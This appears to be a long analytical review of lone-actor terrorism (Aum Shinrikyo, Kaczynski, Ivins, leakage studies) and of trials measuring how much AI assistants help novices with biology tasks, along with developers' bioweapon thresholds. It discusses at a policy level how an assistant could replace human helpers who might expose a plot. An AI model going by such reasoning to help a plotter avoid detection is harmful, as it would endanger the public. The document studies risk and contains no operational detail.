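Researchers study Aum because it attacked, so its history can show that educated people with good prospects are able to join in mass murder, but not how often they do. Aum also had an apocalyptic creed, a domineering leader, great wealth and isolated members all at once, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Bleek warns against generalising from a single case, especially one as strange as Aum.

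After Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, several American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with similar weapons within five or ten years, according to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, published by the University of Maryland. They were generalising from two cases with little in common: a religious movement with thousands of members and, according to investigators, a single scientist at a government laboratory. To estimate how likely another Aum is, researchers would also need to know how many groups had comparable money, graduates and beliefs but never tried to kill anyone.

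## Lone attackers and the people around them

Someone who attacks alone has no leader like Asahara to keep the plan going. If ties to ordinary people prevent attacks, as social control theory holds, lone actors should have unusually few such ties. Researchers who checked this by collecting lone actors' biographies found that many were isolated, but most had relatives, friends or fellow extremists who knew something about their views or plans.

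### How isolated they are

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) covers 119 people who planned or carried out lone attacks in the United States and Europe. All had been convicted or had died during the attack. The researchers relied mostly on news reports and court documents, and three people coded each case independently.

Of the attackers studied in *Bombing Alone*, 53 per cent were socially isolated and 37 per cent lived alone, according to forensic psychiatrist Welner's review of the study. Half were single, 22 per cent were separated or divorced, and 40 per cent were unemployed. Yet 48 per cent had met members of a wider political network face to face, and 35 per cent had been in touch with such people online.

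Welner finds these contacts unimpressive because 65 per cent of the sample had none online. But some people may have had only one kind of contact, so the share with at least one kind could be anywhere from 48 to 83 per cent. Welner's stronger objection is that the sample included pairs who acted without a group, and people who can work with even one partner may differ from those who can't work with anyone.

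Eight per cent of the attackers held a doctorate, compared with about 2 per cent of American adults today. This fits poorly with Amodei's view that highly trained people have too much to lose. However, few lone attacks require a doctorate, and reporters are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone actors with a sample of the general public and found that the public were more likely to have been to university. Both results could be right if many lone actors left education early and a few stayed for a long time.

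Lone actors were also less likely than members of the public to have children, and more likely to be unemployed or to have been in prison. Social control theory predicts these differences, but the PIRUS studies could not test for them.

Estimates of how many attackers are isolated depend heavily on how isolation is defined. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 in which at least three people were hurt or killed. Its researchers classed 29 per cent of the 180 attackers as withdrawn, loners or anti-social, and they did not count people who simply had few friends. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined the police files on 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States. All of them either lived with someone or had significant contact with another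 person in the year before the attack. Most attackers in these two studies had personal grievances and no political cause, so the results may not apply fully to terrorists.

### Why some attackers end up alone

*Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 45 lone actors with 58 people who had planned or carried out attacks as part of a group. All were right-wing extremists or jihadists, mostly from Europe and North America. People who knew them had noticed poor social skills in 62 per cent of the lone actors and 23 per cent of the group members. The lone actors were also more isolated and less likely to have a partner. Seven per cent of them were raising children while they radicalized, compared with 21 per cent of the group members.

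The lone actors seem to have lacked close relationships more than they lacked contact with other people. In both groups, 78 per cent kept some pro-social ties, broadly meaning ties to law-abiding people, and the two groups did not differ clearly in whether they had a job or were in education.

Schuurman and Carthy suggest that isolation and weak social skills keep some people out of extremist groups. These people may attack alone as a last resort rather than to avoid detection. The group members had longer criminal records, which Schuurman and Carthy take as a sign that these members moved in circles where extremist groups recruit.

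Everyone in the comparison was a terrorist, so the comparison can help explain why some terrorists act alone, but it cannot show that isolation makes people violent. The finding about social skills may also partly reflect hindsight. More than four-fifths of the cases rest entirely on secondary sources, and a reporter who knows that someone attacked alone may be quicker to call them awkward.

Stefan Malthaner and three co-authors put more emphasis on lone actors' links to radical movements. They reconstructed the lives of 25 lone actors from Gill and colleagues' sample, looking at how each person's relationships formed and broke, and found two broad patterns. "Peripheral" lone actors adopt a movement's ideas but never become full members, because they lack the confidence to come forward or because the others turn them away. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, is one of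 the team's examples. "Embedded" lone actors have belonged to a radical group or milieu. Some drifted away from it or lost its trust, while others stayed and planned an attack of their own. Mohammed Bouyeri was still part of a jihadist group when he murdered the Dutch film-maker Theo van Gogh in 2004. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) summarises the team's results and applies them to a larger set of cases.

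Lindekilde and colleagues conclude that most lone actors have contact with radical people or groups. This may be exaggerated, because Malthaner's team selected people whose radicalization and social ties were especially well documented. Someone with hardly any ties leaves less to document, so such people may have been less likely to be selected.

Poor social skills cannot explain every case either. Of the 55 lone actors in the larger set, 23 stayed active in radical circles while planning alone. Lindekilde and colleagues call another 10 "volatile", meaning that they were impulsive and often had a history of violent crime. Many of them were popular, but radical groups thought them too unreliable to include.

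One volatile attacker, Omar el-Hussein, left a Danish prison in 2015 with few relationships to return to. He immediately asked social services for help finding work and getting his life in order, but received none. Soon afterwards he killed two people in Copenhagen. Lindekilde and colleagues describe this as "unfreezing", in which someone who loses routines and relationships has less to lose through violence. The idea resembles Hirschi's theory of crime. However, many people leave prison in the same position, and very few of them attack anyone.

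Isolation may therefore both raise and lower the danger a person poses. It removes some of the reasons not to attack, but someone rejected by a group also loses access to its money, teachers and help.

### Who hears of a plan, and what they do

Most lone actors disclose their beliefs or intentions to other people before an attack, whether deliberately or carelessly. This disclosure is called leakage. The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project looked for it in 120 cases across Europe, and Ellis and Pantucci (2016) report the results in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. The table compares their overall figure with those from the other studies.

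| Study | People studied | What others knew or heard | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | 119 lone actors | Commitment to an extremist ideology | 79% |
| Gill and colleagues | 119 lone actors | Details of research, planning or preparation | 58% |
| Schuurman and Carthy | 43 lone actors | An intention to use violence | 60% |
| Silver and colleagues | 63 active shooters | An intention to harm someone | 56% |
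| Ellis and Pantucci | 120 lone actors | Extreme views or an intention to act | 46% |

Ellis and Pantucci used one of the broadest definitions but found the lowest rate, possibly because they had to rely on public sources and some of their cases got little press coverage. The figures for intentions and plans matter most for prevention, because many people with extreme views never act on them.

The audience for leakage varies with the attacker's ideology. Ellis and Pantucci found that 45 per cent of leakage by religiously inspired attackers was to friends or family, compared with 18 per cent for right-wing attackers, who more often posted online. The 31 ISIS-inspired people in a set of American court records tended to express general support for the cause in writing online, but they more often shared intentions and details by word of mouth with people they took to be fellow sympathisers. Some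 of these confidants were working for the FBI.

Partners and relatives are well placed to notice a change. In the FBI study, partners had noticed worrying behaviour in 87 per cent of the shooters who had a partner, family members in 68 per cent of all cases and co-workers in 40 per cent. An attacker who lives alone and has no partner may therefore say as much as others do but have nobody nearby to put the signs together.

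People who notice worrying behaviour in a future attacker often do nothing about it. In 83 per cent of the FBI's cases somebody spoke to the future shooter about the behaviour, in 54 per cent somebody who had noticed it did nothing, and in 41 per cent somebody told the police. These figures overlap because several people usually noticed something, and each could respond differently to different incidents. Silver and colleagues suggest that those closest to a shooter may stay silent out of loyalty, disbelief or fear of the consequences. They also warn that some of the behaviour looked alarming only after the attack.

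Some warnings reach the authorities but do not prevent an attack. The man who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred three times to government prevention programmes, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*. The gunman who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had been investigated twice.

An example with invented numbers shows why officials struggle to pick out the dangerous cases. Suppose a population of a million includes five future attackers, four of whom worry someone, and 1 per cent of everybody else behaves in an equally worrying way. If people reported every case, officials would receive about 10,000 reports, and only 1 in 2,500 would concern a future attacker. For the same reason, a friend who decides that a worrying remark is probably harmless will nearly always be right.

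### People the samples miss

All these studies cover only people who attacked or whose plots came to light, so they miss anyone who considered an attack and gave up unnoticed, including people whose friends or relatives talked them out of it. If this happens often, leakage rates among known attackers understate how often people who plan attacks tell someone. Suppose 100 people begin to plan an attack and half of them tell someone. If friends dissuade 40 of those 50, and 25 of the other 50 give up on their own, 35 people remain. Researchers would find leakage in only 10 of those 35 cases, or 29 per cent, although half of the original 100 had told someone.

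The opposite error is also possible, because leakage is one way police find plots. Plotters who tell nobody and then lose interest are the least likely to appear in any database. Ellis and Pantucci found that 40 per cent of the right-wing attackers whom police identified before an attack came to light partly by chance, for instance during an investigation into another crime. If police found so many this way, they probably missed others altogether.

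Researchers therefore cannot use leakage rates to estimate how often social ties prevent violence. They would have to follow people who had expressed violent intentions, including those who never acted on them.

### Whether lone attackers kill more people than groups

Lone attackers have no group to help them, so one would expect them to kill fewer people. Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, tested this with attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. Phillips's summary for general readers, *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (The Monkey Cage, 2016), gives an average of almost one death per group attack and about half that per lone attack. Figures from the sociologist Ramón Spaaij, which War on the Rocks cites, show a similar gap, with 0.62 deaths per lone attack and 1.6 per terrorist attack of any kind.

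Phillips found the reverse in the United States. He attributes this to American police and intelligence agencies being unusually good at disrupting organized plots, because they can intercept the plotters' communications and follow members across state lines. This could explain why groups do badly there, but not why lone attackers kill more people there than they do elsewhere. Phillips leaves that question open and mentions easier access to high-capacity weapons as one possibility.

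An effect of gun access would also be consistent with organization being important. Lawfare's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* attributes the low toll of most lone attacks partly to one person having to do everything. That disadvantage matters less where a single person can easily buy a very deadly weapon.

In *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, Turner, Chermak and Freilich limited their comparison to 230 American extremist attacks in which somebody died, so that groups which try to avoid killing would not distort the result. After adjusting for weapons, ideology and other factors, they found about 0.6 deaths in an attack by an organized group for every death in a lone attack. Most of the differences in deaths were marginal, but the gap was much wider for deaths and injuries combined, at roughly 0.3 to 1. Because they left out attacks that killed nobody, their comparison excludes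 every failure, and lone actors and groups may fail at different rates.

The number of attacks also matters. According to the National Institute of Justice, lone actors made up less than 10 per cent of known terrorists in the United States between 1980 and 2015 but were responsible for 65 of 264 incidents, or 25 per cent. This is partly because an attack by ten people counts as one incident. CNA says lone actors are also harder to catch and agrees with the American government that they are the country's deadliest terrorist threat. Few jihadists in the United States now seem to have formal links to foreign groups, but CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* finds that the average attack has become less deadly since ISIS was at its height.

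Averages this low are a poor guide to mass-casualty attacks, because most of the attacks they include killed nobody. At the upper end, one man driving a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016, and the 19 hijackers of September 2001 killed almost 3,000. A lone attacker can kill dozens of people by simple means, but the data include too few technically difficult attacks to show how much working alone hampers someone who attempts one.

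### Theodore Kaczynski

Amodei's short list of exceptions includes the two best-known American cases of scientifically trained lone attackers. One is Theodore Kaczynski, who entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan and became an assistant professor at Berkeley. He resigned in 1969, and from 1971 he lived in a small cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. Most were aimed at one or a few people, but in 1979 he put a bomb on an airliner. It filled the passenger cabin with smoke, but the plane landed safely.

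Kaczynski seems to fit social control theory only in part. He harmed nobody while he had a university post, and the bombings began nine years after he gave it up. But Sally Johnson, the psychiatrist who examined him for the court in 1998, reported that he dated his wish to kill to 1966, when he was still a graduate student with a promising future. By his own account, he took the Berkeley job mainly to save money for land. His career may have delayed the violence, but, like the graduates who joined Aum, he was never strongly committed to his work. His withdrawal from society was probably as much a result of his hostility as a cause of the attacks.

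Kaczynski is also a counterexample to the objection that isolated people lack patience. He kept going for 17 years with no group to encourage him, using practical skills his doctorate had not taught him. But he was exceptionally able and disciplined, so his example doesn't show that the unskilled and often disturbed people in Amodei's argument would persist too.

Kaczynski's family finally stopped him. In 1995 newspapers published his 35,000-word manifesto against industrial society. His sister-in-law, Linda Patrik, suspected that he had written it, and his brother David recognised ideas and phrases from old letters. David went to the FBI through a lawyer, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. By then he had broken with his family, and his affection for them had not kept him from carrying out attacks. They could still identify him because they knew how he thought and wrote, but they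 did so only after the manifesto was published.

### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins stayed involved in his work, family and community. He was a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, where he helped develop anthrax vaccines. He was married with two children, played music at his church and volunteered for the Red Cross. In 2003 the Defense Department gave him its highest award for civilian staff.

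The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins alone had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence. The FBI had earlier concentrated on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and compensated. Some of Ivins's former colleagues never accepted that he was guilty. One of them, Henry Heine, argued that preparing the anthrax would have taken so long that people at the laboratory would have noticed.

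The FBI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its scientific methods. Their committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the source of the anthrax in the letters. The genetic findings were consistent with the FBI's view that it came from a flask in Ivins's charge, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The committee took no position on his guilt. The rest of the case against him was circumstantial, including his unexplained hours alone in the laboratory at night and his behaviour during the investigation.

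If the FBI was right, the case seriously challenges the idea that a career restrains people. Investigators believed that Ivins feared for the vaccine programme he had spent much of his career on, and hoped the letters would revive interest in it. In Hirschi's terms, he had a strong commitment, but it gave him a motive. A career deters someone from an attack that would end it, but perhaps not from one they expect to get away with and that might save it. He may also not have wanted many deaths, since the first letters included an instruction to take an antibiotic.

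People around him saw signs of trouble. He had written to a former colleague about paranoid and delusional thoughts. In 2000, the year before the letters, he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The counsellor alerted the police, who said they could do nothing without the woman's full name or address. In 2011, a panel of behavioural experts led by a psychiatrist who had been a consultant to the FBI reviewed his psychiatric records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from secret work. The Army, which had given him expertise and access, could have found this out but had not looked, so it knew less about his state of mind than his counsellor did.

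These disclosures happened whether or not he sent the letters, so they are evidence of how an institution can fail to notice a troubled employee. The argument about his career, however, depends on his guilt. If somebody else sent the letters, we know nothing about what that person had to lose or who might have noticed.

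## What trials of AI help for novices have measured

By 2001 Bruce Ivins had worked in an Army laboratory for two decades. Researchers can test whether an AI assistant gives beginners some of the skill that usually takes years of such work. They recruit volunteers, give them tasks that require similar skills, and compare those who have an assistant with those who do not.

### How an uplift trial works

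These experiments estimate uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a task with an AI assistant than with other sources. People generally use the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it does not specify how researchers designed a study, what quantity they estimated, or whether AI helped or hindered.

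Researchers usually assign people at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI assistants. Both groups have the internet because videos, textbooks and forums already teach people a great deal, and comparing an assistant with nothing would count what people could have learned from those sources as the assistant's effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent, patience and traits that nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in results is probably due to the assistant.

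The researchers choose an outcome in advance, so that they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards. They often report it as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share who succeed with an assistant / share who succeed without one

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the assistant doubled the chance of success. Another set of volunteers would have produced a somewhat different ratio, so researchers add a 95 per cent confidence interval. If they repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true ratio. A wide interval means the result is consistent with very different ratios.

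### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together represent a demanding procedure in biology. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human teacher. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous topics. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

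The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them, a risk ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These numbers are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.18. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the interval covers rates with AI from about 1.6 to 17 per cent, so AI could have seriously hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

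The trial was less informative than its designers intended because the tasks were much harder than they expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Most of the secondary results favoured AI. In a task that involved growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely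 gave a modest benefit, and a tripling of the chance of success seems unlikely for the models and novices they studied.

The researchers had expected the cell task to depend on tacit knowledge from a mentor, but more than half the people without AI learned it from the internet and practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. People who used AI heavily were no more successful at this task than people who used it little.

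These findings are already old for this field. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give more accurate advice, and novices have since had more practice with assistants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

### Plans, instructions and test answers

Earlier studies mostly judged written work. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (January 2024) described an exercise in which teams of experts, playing malicious non-state actors, planned an attack. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk", but in discussing the study's limits it called for more sensitive tests with more models and more researchers. OpenAI instead asked individuals to find key pieces of information for a set scenario, and reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, its leading model then.

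Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their results. RAND had judged only plans, and OpenAI only the collection of information. Walsh also quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk", which is a stronger claim than saying that one exercise could not measure an increase.

At the end of 2025 RAND published a much more worrying paper, in which Brent and McKelvey argued that models from 2024 could already guide motivated users to a biological weapon, as they had first argued in a preprint that June. They based this on conversations with three models, which they judged to have given accurate instructions for a laboratory procedure. No novice tried to follow the instructions, and there was no comparison group using only the internet. The two RAND publications can both be right, since a model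 may describe a procedure correctly without improving an expert team's plan.

A model that gives specialists accurate instructions may still be of limited use to a beginner, because specialists ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. In the laboratory trial, novices often received wrong advice on one of the harder tasks, even though they used newer models than Brent and McKelvey did.

Anthropic's estimate from mid-2025 lies between these positions. Amodei writes that the company's measurements showed substantial uplift in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He does not explain there how Anthropic measured success. In the company's main published trial from that period, participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). They were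 split into two groups of only eight to ten people. One group had basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude, Anthropic's assistant, with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. If the estimate rests on this trial, it also depends on the assumption that a better plan for acquiring a weapon leads to a better chance of acquiring one.

Both intervals reported by Hong and colleagues include a doubling and exclude a tripling. But this comparison is not a proper check on either figure, because one concerns written plans and the other laboratory work. Anthropic called the stronger protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 a precautionary decision, so it did not need a precise estimate to justify them.

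The largest effect comes from a test of problem-solving on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with AI also did better than experts who had only the internet.

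That figure probably overstates the rise in scores. The biggest increase on any one set was about fourfold, so an overall 4.16 is more likely a ratio of odds than of scores. If people without AI answered 20 per cent of questions correctly, multiplying the odds by 4.16 would give a score of 51 per cent, about two and a half times as high.

Even so, the results differ greatly from those of the laboratory trial, although the two studies used many of the same models. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. A novice can succeed in a written test by passing on the model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to act on the answer and notice when something goes wrong.

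| Study | Who took part | What the researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Expert teams playing attackers | Written plans | No measurable change in risk |
| Brent and McKelvey | No novices | Instructions from three models | Accurate enough to guide a motivated user |
| Anthropic's trial, in Future of Life Institute | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plans | Possibly the basis for "doubling or tripling" |
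| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Answers to questions and coding problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completed laboratory work | Ratio of 0.79 for the core tasks, about 1.4 for a typical task |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed the effect of AI, but almost all their participants had very little experience, so they would probably have missed such a difference.

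### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Developers also use tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs. Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In June 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

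The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then changed the second threshold, CB-2. It had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The new wording is defensible, since almost any good research tool helps researchers significantly. But it sets a higher bar, so a model now below CB-2 might have crossed it under the earlier wording.

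In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the new CB-2 threshold, because it shared several weaknesses with Claude Mythos 5.1 that limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic released it with expanded biological safeguards.

In November Anthropic reached the same judgment on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which participants, including teams of experts, used the model on two research scenarios. No report from this exercise or earlier ones had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days,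 compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

Those last figures are opinions about what would have happened without AI, whereas a randomised trial measures this in a comparison group. The laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust such opinions, because between its second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI came to think it was helping them less. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold, but wants to know what score would have crossed it and doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

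### What the trials hold fixed

All these tests concern the skill barrier. Participants in the laboratory trial had answered advertisements, given written consent and completed a safety course, and an ethics board had approved the work. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the trial. Participants had an innocent reason to be there and did not have to hide the work from a partner or an employer.

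Random assignment also spread any differences in motive evenly between the groups, so the trial compared skill fairly but could not show how many people want to kill or whether an assistant affects that wish. Neither group worked in secret, so the trial also could not show whether AI makes a plan easier or harder for others to notice.

Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post on them, so neither group could ask a human expert for help. Isolating participants in this way let the trial test whether a novice with AI does better than a novice alone, but not how an assistant compares with a human teacher or accomplice. The participants were not isolated in the sense that matters to social control theory, since they could return to their ordinary lives after four hours.

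In the risk formula that Kempkey and colleagues use, an uplift trial measures only part of one term, the success rate. For a technically difficult attack, one can divide that rate in two:

success rate = chance that nobody stops the plan × chance of completing the work if nobody stops it

The trial estimates how AI changes the chance of completing the work, and only for people who already have time, money and equipment. Even an exact estimate would not show how many people attempt attacks or whether AI changes that number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people attempt an attack in a decade, 1 in 5 goes unnoticed, and 1 in 20 of those completes the work. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.1 per decade. If AI doubles the chance of completing the work, the number rises to 0.2. If the prospect of AI help also doubles the number of attempts, it rises to 0.4. If only one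 person in a thousand years would have tried, doubling the chance of completing the work would add just 0.0001 per decade.

The trial offers a little evidence on patience. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, although most of them were failing at the core tasks. So ordinary people will persist with difficult laboratory work for eight weeks when someone pays them and expects them to turn up, but an isolated attacker has neither incentive. The AI group started more of the tasks than the internet group but reported about as much frustration and effort. This is weak evidence that assistants of that time did not make a long project less discouraging, though the participants' pay may have hidden a difference between the groups in who would have given up.

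The trial may overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Attackers would not have a laboratory ready for them, and they would have to hide their work from supervisors and colleagues. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study the subject at home, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for five years.

Researchers cannot recruit would-be attackers, but they could use harmless tasks to vary some of the missing conditions. They could stop paying participants to attend and test whether people with an assistant persist longer than people without one. They could also compare an assistant with a human tutor. Such trials would not measure the wish to kill, but they could partly replace guesses about patience with measurements.

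### How developers describe the attacker

In published threat models, developers describe who might misuse a model and how, but they mostly take motive for granted. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* defines attackers by their resources and expertise. It considers "individuals or small groups with limited resources" for existing weapons, and moderately resourced attackers, including teams with expert support, for novel weapons that might cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly discusses help for "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability", and calling someone a threat actor already assumes that they want to do harm.

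The February report's summary also rates the overall risk from each kind of weapon. Any such rating depends on an assumption about how many people would attempt an attack, but the summary doesn't give a number.

Companies have good reasons to leave motive out of a capability threshold. A company can test what its AI model does, but it cannot count the people who would use it to kill. When the possible harm is vast, it is prudent to assume that at least one such person exists when deciding whether to add a safeguard. That assumption is less suitable for estimating how much danger an AI model creates. Righetti's model instead estimates both how many people would attempt an attack and how many would be able to carry one out.

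Amodei's account of the attackers is much fuller than the one in the thresholds. His fear about malicious people of average ability corresponds roughly to CB-1, and his concern that people who already have expertise might become able to cause even greater destruction corresponds roughly to CB-2. If he is right that experts seldom want to attack because they have so much to lose, a model that crossed CB-2 might add few attackers but make the worst attacks far more severe. Neither threshold depends on whether an expert still has a career and a family.

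Access rules come closer to taking social ties into account. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The least restricted help therefore goes mainly to people who have an employer and colleagues. This partly restores the old link between skill and social ties, but it relies on institutions to know their own staff, which they do not always do. The Army, for example, had not found out what Ivins told his counsellor.

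## Assistants in place of teachers and accomplices

Volunteers in the uplift trials could not ask a human expert for help, but people who plot real attacks have often learned from and worked with others. A manual cannot answer their questions, and a human mentor may report the plan. Kempkey and colleagues argue that an assistant can answer those questions without involving anyone else.

Kempkey and colleagues nevertheless doubt that such help will soon make attacks much deadlier. They note that bomb-making manuals have been easy to find for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If an assistant helps in ways that a manual cannot, the manuals' readers may have failed because they had no mentor, in which case their failures would be a poor guide to what people with assistants will achieve.

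### Which helpers have exposed plots

Replacing a human helper with an AI assistant makes a plot less likely to be discovered only if that helper might have exposed it. Plotters have relied on other people as teachers, planners, colleagues and confidants, and some of these are much more likely than others to give a plot away.

Teachers in extremist groups seldom have a reason to report their pupils. Two of the men who bombed London in 2005 had trained in Pakistan, and their trainers did not stop them. A teacher in an ordinary institution, such as a laboratory supervisor who sees a student every day, is more likely to raise the alarm. An assistant that replaced years of such teaching would remove a person who might report the student, as well as lowering the skill barrier.

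People who plan an attack together have to communicate, and the police can intercept their messages. Phillips thinks this is one reason American agencies disrupt so many organized plots. Someone who plans with an assistant exchanges no messages with fellow plotters.

Committed colleagues can keep a secret for years, as Aum's members did. People with no loyalty to the plotter are more likely to expose the plot. Kempkey and colleagues describe Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist who planned attacks during the 2016 European football championship and tried to buy weapons from a Ukrainian serviceman. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which arrested Moutaux at the border. An assistant could not have replaced the serviceman, because Moutaux wanted weapons from him, not advice.

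Confidants have the clearest record of exposing attackers. Kaczynski's brother identified him, and some ISIS supporters confided in apparent sympathisers who were working for the FBI. A chatbot can also serve as a confidant. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a May 2026 article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, cites the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested after he took a crossbow to Windsor Castle at Christmas 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had already described the plan to a chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend but that, unlike a human girlfriend, could not have called the police.

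A simple formula shows why it matters which helper an assistant replaces. If helper 1 exposes the plot with probability p₁, helper 2 with probability p₂ and so on, and they act independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotter's teacher and accomplice each have a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, a friend has a 20 per cent chance, and a supplier has a 30 per cent chance. The plot then has a 51 per cent chance of staying secret. Replacing both the teacher and the accomplice with an assistant would raise that chance to 56 per cent, while replacing only the friend would raise it to 63 per cent.

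These figures assume that using the assistant never exposes the plot. If the company that runs it had a 20 per cent chance of noticing the plan and alerting the police in time, replacing the friend would gain the plotter nothing. A plotter who gets technical advice from an assistant may also keep talking to friends, the people most likely to expose the plot.

### Attacks in which assistants played a part

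Several people who carried out attacks in 2025 appear to have used assistants beforehand. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, the security consultant Wells (2025) discusses the cases in Las Vegas, Finland and New York. Kempkey and colleagues list Las Vegas, New Orleans and Palm Springs, citing Broekaert and Webber's *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025).

| Attack in 2025 | Reported role of AI | Sign that it changed the outcome |
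|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, January: a driver killed 14 people with a truck | Planning | None; the method requires little skill |
| Las Vegas, January: an explosion outside a hotel, in which only the attacker died | Planning | None; the attacker had military training |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May: a school stabbing by a 16-year-old | Drafting a manifesto and preparing the attack | None; the method requires little skill |
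| Palm Springs, California, May: a bomb at a fertility clinic killed the attacker and injured four people | Planning | Unclear |
| New York, June: a man threw an explosive device onto subway tracks | Help in making the device, by the suspect's own account | Unclear |

In each case the assistant seems to have served as a teacher or planner. Wells concludes that none of the three cases he discusses shows AI providing anything hard to get elsewhere. He also doubts that at least two of them were terrorism.

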